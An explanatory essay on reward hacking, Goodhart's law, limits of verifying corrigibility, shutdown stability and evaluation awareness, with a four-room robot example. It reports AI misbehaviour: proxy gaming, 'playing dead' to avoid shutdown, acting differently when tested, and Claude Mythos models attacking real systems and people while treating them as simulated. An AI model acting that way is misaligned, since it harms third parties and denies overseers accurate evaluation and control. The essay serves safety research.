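Under Goodhart's law, a proxy stops being a good one once people optimise for it. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth tells a story about a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, and nails like lumps of steel when they rewarded it for weight.

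*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking for reward functions. A proxy is hackable if increasing its expected value can decrease the expected true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

In the four rooms, suppose a crate in the corner is worth 1 to the person, a crate still in the robot's hands 0.5, and a crate in the doorway 0. A proxy that scores these outcomes 1, 0.2 and 0 ranks them correctly, but it is still hackable because the robot can choose between them at random.

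| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps holding the crate | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Corner 40% of the time, doorway 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always uses the corner | 1 | 1 |

Moving from the top row to the middle one doubles the proxy reward but leaves the person worse off. If holding the crate had a proxy reward of 0.6, the robot could do harm by switching the other way, from a mixture to always holding the crate. Only a value of exactly 0.5 prevents both harms, and that makes the proxy identical to the true reward.

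The same thing happens in larger environments because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. It is the sum of those frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Unless two linear functions rise in exactly the same direction, some small step will raise one and lower the other. Allowing random policies makes steps possible in every direction, so over all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. Skalse and colleagues show that a proxy that leaves out some terms of the true reward or ignores fine distinctions is usually hackable.

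The result is less strict for a finite list of policies. If the robot can only always hold the crate, always use the corner or always use the doorway, the proxy above is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of the general theorem, in which useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies whose visit frequencies don't all lie on one line. A developer using a score to choose among ten finished models has a finite list, whereas training adjusts a policy in tiny steps. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists, but the developer may not have found it. The paper also proves a similar impossibility result for agents that exploit errors in a model of their environment, which has no exception for finite lists.

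Training on a hackable proxy can still end well. In the table, always using the corner has both the highest proxy score and the highest true reward, so a robot trained for long enough would reach the right policy.

### Staying close to a known policy

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement of unhackability too restrictive and offers a weaker one. It starts from a reference policy, such as a language model before training on ratings. A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward across what the reference policy does. Reward hacking occurs if optimising this proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy. The paper shows that limiting the distance from the reference policy can prevent this:

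True gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × *D*)) / *r*

Here *r* is the correlation, and both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy. *D* is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the two policies differ. For a single decision, it is the sum over outcomes of (new share)² / (old share), minus 1. It becomes very large if the new policy often does something that the reference policy rarely does.

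The true reward is 1 for a crate in the corner and 0 for one in the doorway, however the crate stands. Suppose a program scores photographs of the four rooms and gives the same values, except that a bug makes it give 1.2 for a crate standing on end in the doorway. The reference robot stands a crate on end there only 1% of the time, so the correlation between the program's scores and the true reward is 0.97.

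| Policy | Corner | Doorway, flat | Doorway, on end | *D* | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Best proxy score with *D* at most 1 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 1 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Best proxy score with no limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 99 | 1.20 | 0 |

The robot learns to exploit the bug every time if there is no limit, but mostly learns to use the corner once the limit is added. The formula then guarantees a true reward of at least 0.89.

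Developers who train language models on ratings often already penalise the model for moving away from its earlier version, usually by comparing the two versions' action probabilities. *Correlated Proxies* argues for comparing how often each version reaches each state and takes each action there, because small changes in action probabilities can add up to very different outcomes.

To use the guarantee, developers need the correlation, which requires knowing the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. A small sample can miss the bug. In 100 trials, there is a 37% chance that the reference robot never stands a crate on end in the doorway. The proxy would then match the true reward perfectly in the sample, so the estimated correlation would be 1 and the formula would place no limit on *D*.

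### A definition that survives optimisation

Wentworth proposes finding better definitions. Suppose engineers try to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio by designing it so that the radio signal has zero correlation with the internal signals. An adversary might still learn something from more complicated statistics. For example, if the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the radio signal is its square, the correlation is zero but the mutual information is 0.92 bits. If the mutual information were zero, no analysis of the radio signal could reveal anything about the internal signals.

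Wentworth calls a definition that survives this kind of pressure a "True Name", and argues that alignment needs such definitions for concepts like goals, optimisation and perhaps corrigibility. Testing a True Name means showing, by proof and by experiment, that systems which satisfy the definition also have the other properties people expect of the concept.

In the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?*, a reader called TLW objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite sample. Suppose we toss two fair coins three times each, and both come up heads, heads, tails. The mutual information in this sample is 0.92 bits, although the coins are independent.

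Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is within 0.1 of the true utility everywhere, maximising the proxy gives a true utility at most 0.2 below the maximum. The serious failures come from proxies that are accurate in familiar cases and far off elsewhere, like the program that scored the crates. Wentworth also argued that engineers can design a device with almost no leakage even though mutual information is hard to compute in general. TLW answered that this depends on knowing how the device works inside, whereas for a physical system we only have samples.

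Another commenter, kave, distinguished two ways a secure design can fail. The designers may overlook a channel, such as the device's vibrations, or they may know about a channel but underestimate what an adversary could do with it. A good definition protects against underestimating a known channel, but at most it helps designers look for channels they have overlooked.

Wentworth's argument is convincing as advice for designers, but TLW's objection is harder to avoid with a trained system. Nobody built the network to have a particular amount of mutual information between its actions and their results, so testers have to estimate it afterwards. EELMA's estimates of empowerment, for example, rose with the variety of error messages even though the models weren't being trained to raise the estimates. If they were, an agent could also gain by finding situations where the estimator's neural networks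 are wrong. The definition of mutual information would still be valid, but the estimate might not be, and neither would guarantee that the chosen outcomes are the ones people care about.

### Can a tester check every case?

Even when a system hasn't been trained on the measure, a tester sees only some of what it might do. Nayebi considers an agent that attackers have modified, so testers can't rely on its original design. He proves that no program can correctly determine, for every such agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility.

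The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program, one can build an agent that runs the program, does nothing else until the program stops, and then takes one forbidden action. This agent violates corrigibility if and only if the program stops. A perfect safety checker could therefore determine whether any program stops, so no such checker can exist.

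For example, a robot in the four rooms could check numbers one by one for a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture. It would carry every crate to the corner until it found a counterexample, and then block the doorway. To know whether it will ever block the doorway, we would have to know whether the conjecture is true. We would learn that the robot is unsafe if we saw it block the doorway, but we could not confirm that it is safe by watching it, however long we watched.

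It is still possible to verify some individual agents. A robot whose only action is to stand still is obviously safe. Wentworth points out that programmers routinely write software that they can show will stop, because they choose programs simple enough to analyse. The theorem doesn't apply to a system with a fixed amount of memory in a finite environment, because there are only finitely many situations to check.

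In practice, a language model is hard to verify because nobody could check every possible text one by one, though a proof that used the model's structure might cover many at once. Undecidability rules out a universal checker, but we can infer little from it about how hard it would be to verify one particular model.

Nayebi lists three responses: restricting agents to kinds that testers can verify, accepting statistical guarantees, or relying on several layers of incentives, detection and response. He thinks people are unlikely to accept the restriction and pursues the other two.

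### A limited number of steps

The statistical approach becomes manageable if testers only check what an agent does within a fixed number of steps. Nayebi's procedure runs the agent many times in simulation and records whether each run violated corrigibility. It adds random noise to the results to protect privacy, so a company wouldn't have to reveal its model's weights or its users' data. The agent passes if its estimated violation rate is below one quarter.

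This threshold is much looser than Nayebi's definition of a safe agent, which requires zero probability of a violation within the chosen number of steps. An agent that violates corrigibility in 10% of runs would normally meet the threshold, and running more simulations would only make that result more certain.

Testers could lower the threshold, but they would still need many runs to find rare violations. For a 95% chance of seeing a violation that occurs once in a million runs, they would need about 3 million. Suppose an agent tosses a coin 100 times and misbehaves only after one particular sequence. Its violation rate is about 1 in 10³⁰, so random testing would almost certainly miss the problem. With a short time limit, testers can easily detect frequent violations, but they still can't easily establish that there are none.

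### What counts as a nearby setting?

Testers could draw conclusions about settings they haven't tested if good behaviour in one setting guaranteed good behaviour in similar ones. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) proves two results of this kind about shutdown, which it models as a set of states that an agent can't leave after entering.

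One result applies when the reward function is known and agents earn close to the maximum possible reward. Suppose every policy within *ε* of the best shuts down in fewer than *N* steps on average. Then, in a sufficiently similar setting, every policy within *ε*/2 of the best shuts down in fewer than *N* + 1 steps, as long as no other state is too similar to shutdown.

Two states are similar in this sense if every action earns a similar reward in both and leads to states that are themselves similar. How they look to a person doesn't matter. Two rooms of different colours could be identical by this measure. Two rooms that look the same would be far apart if the door locked in only one of them.

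The condition about states that resemble shutdown is necessary because an agent might "play dead". Suppose the robot has a sleep mode with a 0.1% chance of waking at each step. Someone who watched it for 100 steps would have about a 90% chance of seeing no movement and might conclude that it had shut down. Gunter and colleagues prove that adding a state like this can be an arbitrarily small change by their measure, yet result in no near-optimal agent ever shutting down.

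Their other result covers a fixed policy, such as a language model that has finished training. Each state includes an embedding, the model's numerical representation of its input. A setting is nearby if the embeddings and the probabilities of moving between states have changed only slightly. For small enough changes,

fall in the probability of shutdown < *B* × distance

*B* = (number of shutdown states) × *k* × (1 + *k*), where *k* = 1 / (1 − *λ*)

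Here *λ* is roughly the share of running agents that continue at each step. If *λ* is 0.9 and there is one shutdown state, *B* is 110, so the distance must be below about 0.00009 to keep the fall below one percentage point. If *λ* is 0.99, the distance must be below about 0.000001.

The distance also grows with the number of states, because it includes the total movement of the embeddings multiplied by half the number of states and by a limit on how sharply the model's output can change. With a million states and a limit of 1, a total movement of two ten-billionths would be too much when *λ* is 0.9. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too weak for realistic changes.

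Their definition of safety is also narrow. An agent could resist shutdown for a while and still count as safe if it shuts down later. Any agent would count as safe if we gave it a 0.1% chance of shutting down at every step, since it would then shut down after 1,000 steps on average.

Better models may make the problem harder. Gunter and colleagues expect a more capable model to distinguish tests from real use more clearly, which would push the embeddings of the two further apart. Testers could track that distance, and a large one would show that the guarantee no longer covers real use, but not that the model behaves differently there.

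### How often do models suspect a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes this from evaluation invariance, which is how consistently a model behaves whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model could recognise every test and still behave as it would outside one. Anthropic encourages this combination in its document on how its Claude models should behave.

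Test awareness seems to be common and increasing. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

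Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter criterion and gave a lower figure. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. cheema reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The investigator could examine more than ShutdownMod's judges could, but the results depend on how accurately the tools read the model's internal activity.

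Neither figure shows whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic reports how often awareness affected a choice, but gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation of its risk assessment that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

The direction matters a lot. Suppose a robot suspects it is being tested in 96% of test runs and 20% of real runs, and its behaviour depends only on whether it does.

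| How often the robot blocks the doorway | Rate in tests | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 1% if it suspects a test, 10% if not | 1.4% | 8.2% |
| 10% if it suspects a test, 1% if not | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| 5% either way | 5% | 5% |

The test makes the first robot look about six times safer than it is, and the second more than three times as dangerous as it is. The third robot is invariant, so its suspicion doesn't affect its result.

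Testers could look only at the runs in which a model didn't suspect a test, but there may not be many. If a model never fails in 1,000 independent runs but suspects a test in 960 of them, only 40 runs remain. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate without that suspicion is then 7.2%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 runs counted. Those 40 runs may also be unusual, for example because the tasks were simpler or gave the model less reason to think about its situation.

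### When a model takes reality for a test

A model that mistakes a real environment for a test can do damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

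In a separate incident at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but for invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems, though less prominently.

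These results make it hard to treat a model's stated belief as the cause of its behaviour. Mythos 5 may have attacked because it thought nobody real was involved, or it may have produced that explanation to justify what it was already doing. Improvements are also hard to explain. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognised the evaluation.

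Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that behaves badly only in simulations is still unsafe unless it can reliably recognise reality. If the four-room robot blocks doorways whenever it thinks the person isn't real, the risk depends on how often it mistakes real people for simulated ones. A test with simulated people can't measure that directly.
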